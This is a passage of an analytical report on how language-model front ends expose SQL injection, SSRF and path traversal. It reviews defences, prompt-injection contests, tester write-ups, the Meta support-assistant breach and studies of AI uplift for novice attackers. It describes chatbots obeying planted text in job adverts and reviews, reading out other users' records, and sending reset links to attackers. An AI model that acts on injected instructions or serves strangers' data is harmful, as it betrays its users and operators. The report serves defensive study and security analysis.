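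The best evidence that older defences miss these requests concerns filters on the visitor's text. At the job marketplace, plain English requests changed records and read out a table in every run, so a filter looking for SQL in them would have found none. Pedro and colleagues add that older tools against SQL injection would also miss the finished query, because those tools check the places in a developer's command where user input goes, and a query the model writes from scratch may have no such places. Other attacks are easier to spot. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian always gave TicketOracle the full internal address, which a filter could have looked for in the chat. However, a tester got past such a check on The Librarian by disguising the address.

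The request comes from a trusted component because of how these applications work. TicketOracle's administrative service answered the assistant because both ran on the same server. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports survey figures on how common such arrangements are: 43% of organisations used a shared or generic account for AI agents, 31% let agents act under a person's identity, and only 36% gave an agent its own identity. Organisations could choose several answers, and the survey covered AI agents in general, not only public-facing ones.

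Two studies measured how often code trusts a model's output. One of them, *TaintP2X* by He, Wang and colleagues, examined 4,772 fairly popular open-source projects that used a model and also contained a function an attacker could misuse. Their software reported 101 unsafe routes from the model to such a function, in 75 projects, or 1.6% of those examined. Most led to running code or commands, but 15 led to files, nine to web requests and one to a database. Developers had confirmed only seven by publication. The software also missed eight of 35 known flaws in a separate test.

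Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, found a much higher rate in a smaller sample. Three reviewers read 62 files that called a model and contained a dangerous function, and judged 22 vulnerable, including seven to SQL injection and two to SSRF. But the reviewers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the text going into the prompt, while He and colleagues tried to exclude prompts that no user could influence. Neither figure measures how often attacks succeed.

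Xu and colleagues also explain why code scanners such as CodeQL and Semgrep miss these flaws. The scanners follow untrusted input through a program and warn if it reaches a dangerous function unchecked. They stop tracking it at the call to the model because they do not treat the model's output as untrusted. Yet in 93% of 8,119 cases, text inserted into a prompt influenced the output in some way. A scanner that treated all model output as untrusted would raise too many false alarms, as only 31% of its warnings would have been correct in the files the reviewers read. That is a problem for developers who have to read the warnings, but not for a running application, which can check every value with little computation.

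The evidence on logs is the weakest. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns that when a tool server passes on a client's access token without checking it, the logs of the service behind it may show requests that "appear to come from a different source with a different ...". Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), which covers the same survey as Help Net Security, reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell their agents' actions from people's. That figure is the organisations' own assessment, and ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* notes that the survey was commissioned by Aembit, which sells access controls for software. None of this shows how often investigators fail to trace a real attack. When an attack uses planted text, even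 a log that names a user could mislead investigators, because that user may be the victim who asked an innocent question.

### Where parameterised queries stop helping

Parameterised queries protect the values that go into a command the developer wrote in advance. In a text-to-SQL chatbot, the model writes the command, including which table it uses and whether it reads or deletes that table. The application could still send a value such as "London" separately, but this would not stop a harmful command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore call prepared statements necessary for values that users supply, but insufficient when the model writes the structure of the query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of these systems, still lists parameterised queries as a countermeasure, together with read-only execution and validation of the output. When the model writes the whole query, only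 the last two limit what the query can do.

Developers can restore the old protection by not letting the model write SQL, which is Pedro and colleagues' first recommendation. For instance, the developer writes a query that finds jobs by city, and the model only chooses that query and supplies the city. Users can then ask only the questions the developer foresaw, which removes much of the reason for having a text-to-SQL chatbot. The model can also still supply a value it shouldn't, such as the number of a stranger's order, and a fixed query that finds orders by number will return that order unless the application checks whose it is.

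### What the database can refuse

The main reply to the laundering argument is that the flaw at the sink has not changed. Shi and colleagues describe language models as a possible new source of untrusted input for existing sinks. A check at the sink examines the finished command, path or address, whether a person or a model wrote it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider checks in the application's own code the most important protection because these checks do not depend on how the model behaves.

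The simplest control is a read-only account, which cannot change the database. It would probably have stopped the four attacks on the job marketplace that deleted or changed data, but not the ones that read other people's records. Pedro and colleagues did not test it because they were building extensions for LangChain, and a developer has to set permissions in the database itself. They recommend giving the model as few privileges as possible and keeping sensitive information in tables or databases it cannot reach.

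LangShield is a set of extensions with controls that act on each query between the model and the database. One control, query checking, works out the grammatical structure of a query and rejects anything except a command to read data. In tests, it took 0.7 milliseconds on average.

Query rewriting limits the data a query can read. Suppose user 5 persuades the model to request everybody's email address. Before the query runs, LangShield replaces the users table in the query with a smaller table that holds only user 5's rows, so the attacker gets only their own address. Claiming to be user 2 doesn't help the attacker, because the restriction is not part of the conversation. Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average.

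| Attack on the job marketplace | Query checking | Query rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a table; no rules in the prompt | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Change records; no rules in the prompt | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Read out a table; no rules in the prompt | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Delete a table despite a rule against changes | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Read another user's data despite a rule against it | Not stopped | Stopped |
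| Make the chatbot give other users a false answer | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Change another user's email address through planted text | Stopped | Not stopped |

Together the two controls stopped six of the seven attacks. They missed the planted job advert that made the chatbot tell people there were no jobs. That attack needs only an ordinary database search, so a control on queries has nothing to reject. Pedro and colleagues relied on their model-based guard to stop it.

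LangShield can also load a user's own records into the prompt before the conversation starts. This stopped the same two attacks as rewriting, but it is a weaker control because the model skips the database only if it treats the loaded records as sufficient. The added records also make prompts longer and more expensive.

These results are easier to rely on than a model's refusal rate, because a program that accepts only reading commands treats the same query the same way every time, however the attacker persuaded the model to write it. But Pedro and colleagues tested the controls on attacks they already knew, not on attackers trying to get round them. Rewriting also protects only the tables that a developer has listed as sensitive. Some databases let a reading command call a stored function that changes data. Query checking could miss this, so it makes sense to use a read-only account as well.

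Query checking also doesn't restrict who can read which data. Apache Pinot's tool server had a crude query check and still left every table open.

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* recommends letting users review and override the model's SQL in critical fields such as finance and healthcare. A user who can read SQL might then notice a query triggered by planted text. Review doesn't help when the user is the attacker, because the attacker will approve the query.

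### Permissions that follow the user

Many databases can apply each user's permissions without any rewriting, provided the application identifies the user. When Naik and colleagues built their test assistant this way, an ordinary user could not get private data with any prompt.

Applications can do the same for things other than database rows. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend searching for a requested item only among those the current user may see. The shop chatbot that gave out strangers' addresses would then not have found their orders. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking for the customer's credentials when the model in a similar chatbot tries an action such as returning an order. Alternatively, the application can block the model's access to anyone else's data for the whole session.

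These permissions stop a person who asks for more than they are allowed, but planted text can still use the permissions of whoever reads it. Naik and colleagues obtained social security numbers this way despite the permissions.

### Checks on files and addresses

A path check works the same way whether a person or a model chose the path. Neither Pedro and colleagues nor Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested such a check, so the best evidence comes from flaws developers have fixed, such as those in Anthropic's filesystem server. Fixes can be incomplete. The mcp-atlassian project, for example, fixed its download tool months before its upload tool.

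For SSRF, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build each address itself, from an event number it has checked and a list of permitted destinations. The code should also convert addresses to a standard form and reject internal destinations and unsafe redirects. Real products have had gaps in these checks. The Librarian checked an address as written instead of where it led, and some versions of Open WebUI did not check the addresses that websites redirected them to. If the list of permitted destinations is in the code, an attacker can't extend it by planting a review that claims it has been extended. One such review targeted TicketOracle, which kept its list in the prompt.

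Network rules can block a request even if the tool's own check fails. Under a deny-by-default rule, a server can contact only the destinations its administrators have listed, which would normally exclude the cloud metadata service and other internal systems. But the rule has to be applied on the request's path. TicketOracle's administrative service ran on the same machine as the assistant, so the request would not have passed through a firewall elsewhere on the network. The administrators would have to block it on the machine itself or run the fetching tool somewhere else. The Librarian's start-up did something similar when it had an outside company fetch web pages.

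Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also advise requiring a login for administrative services, so that a request can't gain access just by coming from inside the network. On TicketOracle, a login requirement would have protected the user records even if a request got through.

The TicketOracle tests did not include any of these controls. The only protected version had its rules in the prompt. The case for controls in code and on the network rests on how they work and on experience with ordinary SSRF, and a trial with the same seven models would be a simple way to confirm it.

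### An "inherently confusable" deputy

David C argues in the NCSC article of December 2025 that developers probably can't make the model itself secure. If that's right, controls outside the model matter more.

Unlike a database, a language model has no built-in way to tell instructions from data. Developers can mark which passages are data, try to detect attacks, or train the model to give priority to instructions. David C sees all these methods as attempts to add the missing distinction from outside.

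David C therefore prefers to treat prompt injection as exploiting a confused deputy rather than as code injection. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by tying permission to each thing requested, as Hardy proposed for the compiler. A language model is "inherently confusable", so developers can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

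This argument rests on how models work and is not a proof, and David C says only that a complete remedy may never come. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem. Researchers still lack a precise definition of this separation for language models, and do not know whether anyone could build a useful model that provably respects it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says that no widely adopted solution exists and that defences against prompt injection are not a robust boundary.

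The newest models' results weaken this argument in practice but don't refute it. Even at the success rate OpenAI reported for direct attacks on GPT-6 Sol, about 100 of every million hostile requests would succeed, which might be acceptable to a concert-ticket service but not to a bank.

David C advises developers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and therefore to put most of their effort into safeguards that limit what the system can do without relying on a model. David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. For example, a model reading an email from a stranger should not have access to a company's internal tools, because the company would not give the stranger that access.

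The rule covers the case that per-user permissions miss. In Naik and colleagues' test, the assistant would have lost access to the social security numbers as soon as it read text that an ordinary user had planted. But the rule could also make an assistant much less useful. After reading a stranger's request for a meeting, the assistant could no longer check its owner's private calendar for a free hour.

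David C thinks it is worth marking outside text as data, since this can make injection harder. The article warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword a prompt in endless ways. It also recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's input, output and tool calls. Such a log could link a request that seems to come from the application to the message that caused it. Attackers usually need several attempts to get a prompt right, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal them before they succeed.

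### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

David C cites two papers on designs that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. In one, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, each of which limits what the assistant can do. Their guiding principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
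|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Users can ask only for what the developer foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Planted text can still alter what goes into a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something very limited, such as yes or no | Many tasks do not divide up this way, and a document can still get itself misclassified |
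| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The model that reads can still produce text the attacker controls |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted text | Planted text can still alter the content the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The message has already shaped the request |

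In the dual design, ordinary software passes information between the two models. Suppose the task is to email somebody whose address is in a document. The model that reads the document extracts the address, and the software stores it under a label. The planning model then has the software send the email to whatever address is stored under that label. The planning model never receives the document or the address, so instructions hidden in either cannot reach it.

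An action selector can make parameterised queries usable again, because one of its actions can be a ready-made SQL command with gaps for the model to fill. For a database assistant that has to answer unforeseen questions, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting the model write the query and the code that analyses the results, but never showing it the results. An instruction planted in a job advert could not influence the model, because the model would never read it. But the assistant could no longer notice that its first query had not answered the question and try another. A visitor could also still ask for the users table, since the model has to read the visitor's question. Read-only accounts and per-user permissions are therefore still necessary.

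The other paper describes CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, in which the model writes a program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains information-flow control, a further protection in such systems. The system labels each value by its source and blocks values from untrusted sources from reaching sensitive operations. Strict enforcement can make a system hard to use, so developers often relax it. FIDES, for example, has an option to let through small values such as yes or no, on the grounds that an attacker can't do much with them. Its developers left that option off when they evaluated the system.

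Later work has found limits to these designs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the dual design to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The plan determines which actions run and in what order, so planted text cannot add an action, but it can still influence an action's details, such as the text the agent enters. Earlier systems dealt with this by setting rules for each tool. Such rules are difficult to write for a click, because its effect depends on what is on the screen. The designs also work poorly when the untrusted text is supposed to determine the steps, as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a document.

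Planted text may work without giving an order. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent that ranks products or reviews a paper has to read untrusted text to reach its decision, and that the text can sway the decision without the agent mistaking it for a command. A CV could sway a recruiter's model this way. Separating instructions from data would not prevent this, because the agent is using the data as intended.

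For the three old flaws, the more important gap is that attackers can still influence the values in a tool call. Suppose a user asks an assistant to open the file named in an email, and the assistant plans to do only that. Text planted in the email cannot make it take a second action, but it can name a file outside the permitted folder. This is path traversal, and an ordinary path check would stop it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that hostile data can do harm through a tool's inputs even when the agent ignores every instruction in the data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends isolating components, limiting their privileges, labelling untrusted data, and having software outside the model check each tool call against a policy.

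## How much skill the reported attacks needed, and who carried them out

A check at the database or file system stops beginners and experts alike. If developers leave it out, an attack's success depends partly on what the attacker knows. The evidence on how much that knowledge matters is uneven. Tens of thousands of people have tried to trick chatbots in public contests, but most of those chatbots were not connected to a real system. Reports of attacks on real applications come mainly from testers whom companies pay to look for flaws.

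### What contest players managed

Immersive Labs, a cybersecurity training company, ran a contest from June to September 2023 in which 34,555 players tried to get a password out of a chatbot over ten increasingly difficult levels. Immersive Labs (2024) reported that 88% of players passed at least one level and 17% passed all ten. The company concluded that people "of all skill levels" can manipulate such chatbots.

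The 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because the first level had no protection. *Unveiling the Dark Side of GenAI* (Blythe, Breen and Iqbal, 2025), an analysis of the contest, lists asking directly for the password as the most common technique at that level. At the second level the chatbot had an instruction to keep the password secret, and from the fourth level ordinary code also checked messages for attempts to extract it. The paper also reports that 568 people completed the whole challenge, which is 1.6% of the players, not 17%. The 17% may be a share of those who reached the last level, but neither publication explains the difference.

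Many of the players' techniques needed no technical knowledge, such as asking for a hint or for a poem about the password. According to eSecurity Planet's *Immersive Labs Study Reveals AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability in Bots* (2024), some players worked in cyber security and others were teenagers. Breen told the website that people from non-technical backgrounds "were just as capable" as those from technical ones. But the published results do not separate the two groups, so it is unclear whether any of the 568 were beginners.

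*Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a similar contest that the AI security company Pangea ran in March 2025 with a $10,000 prize. Players entered 329,937 prompts, trying to get secret phrases from a chatbot in three virtual rooms. In the first room, the only protection was instructions in the chatbot's prompt, and Pangea says roughly one attempt in ten got past them.

That figure fits only the first three of the room's five levels, where between 9% and 12% of attempts succeeded. Players made most of their attempts at the fifth level, where 0.4% succeeded, and the rate for the whole room was 2.7%. Players could repeat a level to improve their score with a shorter prompt, so one person could account for several successes. Of the 806 players, 491 (61%) passed at least one level in the first room, and 155 (19%) passed all five.

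The other rooms were much harder. The second added filters on what players could enter and what the chatbot could reveal, and only four of 108 players passed its first four levels. Nobody passed the fifth, where the chatbot could answer only yes or no. The third room added software to detect prompt injection. Joey Melo, a professional tester, was the only one of its 86 players to succeed, and spent two days on it.

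A third contest shows a similar divide. HackerOne, which connects companies with people who look for security flaws, ran it with the hacking-practice site Hack The Box in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 98% of active players solved the first of 11 tasks and 34% solved the last. Active players were those who had solved at least one task, so a high figure for the easiest task was almost certain. More than half of the 504 people who registered solved nothing, although some may never have tried.

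The last task was closer to a real business application, because players had to get round rules about who could read employees' performance reviews. All 124 players who solved at least ten tasks attempted it, and 73 succeeded. Of the 93 who solved fewer, 46 attempted it and one succeeded. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap between the groups, since solving the last task counts towards the ten. Even so, success at easy prompt injection was a poor predictor of success at the harder kind.

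### Why a password is weak evidence about a database

A password contest mainly tests one of the five parts of skill, getting past defences. Players don't have to find the flaw, because the organisers tell them that the chatbot has a secret and can be made to reveal it. They also need no special syntax and don't have to reach a hidden component. In Pangea's first room, for example, the secret was in the chatbot's own instructions. Once players get the password, they don't have to interpret it.

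To get data from a database, an attacker also needs the model to write a working query and the application's account to have permission to run it. Reaching an internal service may require knowing its address, as at TicketOracle. Coaxing a password out of a chatbot doesn't show that a player has either kind of knowledge, or that these attacks can be done without it.

Contests can also make attacks look harder than they are. Asking for the users table at Pedro and colleagues' job marketplace took less skill than passing the middle levels of Immersive's contest. The contest results therefore can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how often attacks on real applications succeed.

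The players also differ from real attackers. They chose to take part, presumably because many of them enjoy this kind of puzzle, and they could keep trying without risk of arrest. They also knew, or at least assumed, that each level had a solution. Someone attacking a company's chatbot doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may give up much sooner.

Leading models also now resist direct attacks far better than the 2023 ChatGPT on which Immersive built its chatbot. A later contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), tested agents based on 22 leading models of the time. Players made 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The players were experts, so the contest is weak evidence of what beginners could have found for themselves. But successful attacks often worked on other models, which makes them more useful to people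 who only copy them.

### What professional testers needed

Two reports from Synack, a company that organises freelance security testers, describe attacks on databases behind AI systems. In both, the testers had professional skills and still spent hours making no progress.

In *Tricking AI to Enable SQL Injection Attacks*, Mohamed describes a client's website whose browser code revealed a way to send requests to the server. An apostrophe in one of those requests caused a database error, the classic sign of SQL injection. Mohamed then ran a widely used program that automates such attacks. It confirmed the flaw but could not extract any data.

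The reason was that a language model sat between the request and the database. It interpreted each request from scratch and sometimes altered it, so identical requests produced different results. Mohamed took about eight hours to work this out, then used detailed knowledge of SQL to get past the model's refusals and copy the database. A beginner who depended on the automated program would have stopped much earlier. The same program might well have succeeded on an older website, so here the model probably raised the skill an attacker needed.

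The second tester, whom Synack's *Hidden Database Access in Your AI Stack* does not name, attacked a chatbot that seemed to reject every hostile request. After hours of trying, the tester noticed that the server was returning its earlier answers along with each new one, and that a few earlier attempts had worked. A post by another researcher then suggested that the chatbot was blocking requests that seemed malicious, rather than requests that contained particular words. Using that idea, the tester got the chatbot to disclose the structure of a database table.

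Synack presents this as a natural-language attack in which the tester sent no SQL. However, the published request includes a short database command, so the tester knew at least a little SQL. A plainly worded request might also have worked, but the account doesn't describe anyone testing one. The tester obtained column names and types, which would help with a further attack, but no customer data.

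Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a case that comes closer to an attack anyone could carry out. A client had left a chatbot exposed on the internet while still developing it, and the site logged every visitor in as an administrator. A tester spent an hour on prompt injection, and the chatbot refused every attempt. But it did explain that it turned questions into database queries, and it listed the tables it could read.

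The tester asked for everything in one of the tables, writing the request partly in SQL. The SQL was probably unnecessary, because the chatbot's job was to translate ordinary questions into SQL. The chatbot replied that the table was too large and offered the first 100 rows instead. The tester accepted and received real, highly sensitive customer data. The client took the site down the same day.

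In this case the model did most of what an attacker would once have had to do. It named the tables, wrote the query and presented the result, and there was no rule to get past. The remaining step was finding the site, which the company's scanning software had done. A member of the public would have needed similar software or a lot of luck.

A chatbot could also make SSRF easier by describing its own server. Melo, the winner of Pangea's contest, warns that it may disclose the server's internal address, software versions and open ports, which would save an attacker some guessing.

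Other assistants have been harder to exploit. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports that researchers at Rein Security had to combine several weaknesses to make a retailer's assistant carry out actions on the company's systems. The two analysts whom Pedro and colleagues hired were also professionals. But professionals are the people most likely to look for such flaws and publish them, while a shopper who stumbled on somebody else's order might not report it. These cases therefore don't show that only professionals can succeed.

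### Shop chatbots that answered strangers

The attack on the shop chatbot mentioned earlier required roughly that little skill. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian credit the discovery to Sumit Shah, who published an account in November 2025, but they don't describe his background. The chatbot didn't check whose order it was showing or limit how many orders one visitor could look up. The order numbers followed a simple pattern, so a visitor could go through them in bulk.

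Shah could ask for an order in a sentence and the model would call the lookup function, so Shah did not need to know the syntax. The model also provided access to an order system that outsiders could not contact directly. But similar flaws in older websites often took little skill to exploit, because the attacker only had to change a number in a web address, so the chatbot saved the attacker less work here than it would have with SQL injection.

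Tenable (2026) found the same weakness in Chat AI, a commercial chatbot from Yuma AI that several online shops use. Anyone who entered a customer's email address or an order number could get that customer's purchases and delivery address. Tenable knew of no fix when it published its advisory. To find out where someone lived, an attacker would need only that person's email address and a guess about where they shopped.

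In both cases, the database ran a query the developer had intended, but the application failed to check who was asking, so neither is SQL injection, path traversal or SSRF. They are still relevant because a text-to-SQL chatbot can read out other people's records when the same check is missing.

### Criminal use of a front end

The clearest case of criminals exploiting a language-model front end also involved a missing check. Meta's AI support assistant helped people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. Attackers asked it to send a password-reset link to their own email address, and it did. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected. The breach began on April 17, 2026, and Meta discovered it on May 31.

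Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Meta maintains that the assistant itself worked as intended. It also calls its Nebraska count an upper limit, since the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets. The national total is probably an upper limit for the same reason.

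The attackers may have needed little deception, because sending reset links was the assistant's job. Krebs on Security (2026), a website that reports on cybercrime, nevertheless describes them as having tricked it. Instructions circulated on the messaging service Telegram, where pro-Iranian hackers posted a video of the method. Somebody used the method to deface the Instagram account of the Obama White House. The hackers said it failed against accounts that required a second proof of identity at login, a control that did not depend on the assistant.

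Anyone who had seen the video needed almost no technical knowledge beyond how to use a common privacy tool, though whoever discovered the method may have known much more. The breach had gone on for about six weeks before word spread on several Telegram channels, so the earliest attackers probably did not learn the method from the public instructions. Nobody has published who they were or what they could have done unaided. The incident shows that an attack through a front end can require very little skill and still reach thousands of people, but it is not a confirmed case of a beginner carrying one out.

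The table applies the same questions to the main cases.

| Case | Who found the flaw | What the finder knew or had | What the model took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synack, website with a hidden model | Mohamed, a professional tester | SQL and web-testing tools | Very little; it made the attack harder at first |
| Synack, chatbot | An unnamed professional tester | Some SQL, testing tools and another researcher's advice | Reaching the database and presenting the result |
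| Black Lantern Security, unfinished chatbot | An unnamed professional tester | Scanning software and some SQL | Naming the tables, writing the query and presenting the result |
| Shop chatbot | Sumit Shah, background not reported | The pattern of the order numbers | Calling the lookup function |
| Meta's support assistant | Unknown | Unknown; later attackers had a video | Requesting the reset link |

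None of these reports describes a criminal using a front end to exploit SQL injection, path traversal or SSRF, and there appears to be no confirmed public case of a novice doing so. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) examined criminal forum posts up to December 2025 and found no discussion of practical attacks on businesses' language models, apart from some talk of badly built websites.

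This absence is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare. The forum researchers studied sites that anyone can join and acknowledge that criminals may have moved to services such as Telegram, where the instructions for the Meta attack spread. Companies may also miss an attack that consists of a polite question, or fix the flaw without announcing it. But if beginners were regularly emptying databases through chatbots, some victims would probably have come forward by now.

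### Attacks that go round the model

Reports of "AI hacks" often describe attacks that didn't require persuading a model. SRLabs, a security company, reviewed a large organisation's public AI assistant and found the address of the server behind it in the web page's code. The server was running in a mode meant for developers, which exposed far more than the chat did. SRLabs writes that the most severe flaws in AI assistants often have nothing to do with prompt injection. The attempts that Veriti recorded against a ChatGPT-branded program may not have required persuading a model either.

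Such attacks may be more common than attacks through the model, but they require the older skills. They are evidence that companies deploy AI software carelessly, but not that attacks have become easier for beginners.

Some attacks combine ordinary language with technical manipulation. Landerer, Martinez and colleagues examined 20 chatbot plugins, ready-made components that website owners can add to their pages. Eight of them, in use on more than 1,500 websites, did not verify the record of the earlier conversation, so an attacker could invent a history in which the chatbot had already agreed to something. The attacker could write this history in ordinary language, but inserting it would normally mean altering the data the browser sends, which most visitors would not know how to do.

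### Collier's warning

Ben Collier, one of the researchers behind the forum study, expects the main danger to come from careless adoption of AI. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, he warns that companies and members of the public who adopt poorly secured AI systems are exposing themselves to "catastrophic new attacks" that criminals could carry out "with little effort or skill". This is a forecast, not a finding of the study, which looked at how criminals use AI themselves.

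The claim that these attacks need little skill is well supported. Meta's assistant, the two shop chatbots and Black Lantern's client all gave strangers something valuable in response to a fairly ordinary request. Landerer and colleagues' survey suggests that poorly secured chatbots are common enough for attackers to find more of them.

The description "catastrophic" has less support so far. The attackers in the Meta case took over accounts, which was serious for the owners, but Meta disabled the assistant the day it discovered the problem. A company that runs a single assistant for everyone can stop an attack much faster than thousands of website owners can each fix an old SQL injection flaw. But because everyone used the same assistant, one missing check put every account without a second login step at risk. The damage from the next such mistake will depend mainly on what the company lets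 its assistant do.

Attacks that need little skill are also less new than the warning suggests. Copying instructions for a chatbot is much like copying the SQL injection string of 2008, except that the instructions are in English. A beginner usually has no idea what to change when a copied SQL string fails, but can understand an English sentence and try another. This gives beginners a better chance of adapting an attack, though judging by the contests, most still fail once a chatbot has more than basic protection.

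*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* suggests that few criminals seem to have tried because most businesses had not yet fully automated their work with AI agents, which left attackers few worthwhile targets. The researchers think new criminal markets will probably appear once businesses do so. If this explanation is right, the number of known cases is small because companies had entrusted little to their assistants, and it could rise without attackers becoming more skilled.

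## Attackers who use a model as their own tool

Attackers who bring their own model have far more possible targets than those who misuse a company's AI, as happened with Meta's support assistant, because they can also attack software with no AI in it, such as a hospital's record system. The evidence on these attacks is better in one respect, because researchers have compared beginners working with and without AI.

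### Beginners with chatbots

The largest controlled test is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The trial gave AI access to half of its 157 participants, who varied in skill. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants tried three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack. These were capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The AI group used leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

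Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it, while technical participants' rate was only 5 points higher. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

That result doesn't rule out a real benefit. If half the participants were novices, there would be about 39 in each group. The difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of up to 22 points at 95% confidence, so the trial could easily fail to confirm a true gain of 18 points.

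AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think the chatbots gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Novices who completed a challenge were also 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. Half of the people with AI had a request refused at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured help from models with safeguards, and a less restricted model might have helped more.

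*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found a modest benefit for "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on other people's programs. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, each divided into steps. Some had code written by mid-2025 models, while the others had only the internet, which real beginners already have.

Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that someone with the code would do better than someone without it, but the interval of 46% to 72% includes 50%, which would mean no effect. The group with the code did better on seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

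Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both ways, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly on one set of tasks tend to do better on the next, even without help. One extra step is also well short of a completed attack. Like RAND's trial, the study suggests that the models of 2025 helped beginners get started more than finish.

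### Contests in which weaker players gained less

A live contest at an American university gives some idea of why beginners didn't get further. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to 41 of the 95 players and analysed 2,299 chat messages. Twenty-two of the 41 reported little or no expertise in the subject.

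Poor prompts often held players back more than the model's reasoning did. Novices tended to leave out technical details, and some repeated nearly the same request, hoping for a better answer. But others with little or no knowledge used the assistant to learn the concepts they lacked, then solved challenges they could not otherwise have attempted.

Experience with AI partly made up for a lack of security knowledge. Players with little security expertise but plenty of AI experience got competitive scores, while players with more security expertise and little AI experience solved few challenges. But Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by the number of security challenges players said they had solved with AI, so the successful group was not entirely new to hacking. The study also had no comparison group without the assistant, so we can't tell how much the assistant improved scores.

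NeuroGrid, a much larger contest, did have teams without AI. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one of its 36 challenges on November 20–23, 2025. Two reports on the results seem to disagree about weaker teams. Mitchell's (2026) *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* reports that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI raised the proportion of challenges solved, with the largest gains among lower-ranked teams. Teams with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%.

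Both results can be true, because weaker teams could have solved more challenges while taking longer over them. The extra successes may explain part of the slowdown. If a weak team solves a hard challenge only because it has AI, its slow time raises the AI group's average, while a similar team without AI never solves the challenge and so adds no time to its own group's average.

Neither result cleanly measures how much AI helped, because teams chose whether to use it. Setting up an agent takes some skill, so teams that entered with one may have been better to begin with. Low-ranked contestants also aren't necessarily beginners. At the top of the ranking, the best human-only team solved more challenges than the best team with AI.

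*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows one student who used an AI agent to learn this kind of hacking. The agent made it easier to get started by providing an overview and some structure. But this student was not a true beginner either. The student was one of the two researchers, had about six years' experience running computer systems, and so knew far more than most people who have never heard of SQL injection.

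### The same challenges without the beginner

An agent can run a command, read the result and decide what to try next, so it needs much less guidance than a chatbot. RAND tested this by giving the challenges from its trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models solved each challenge in under an hour and that the full set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

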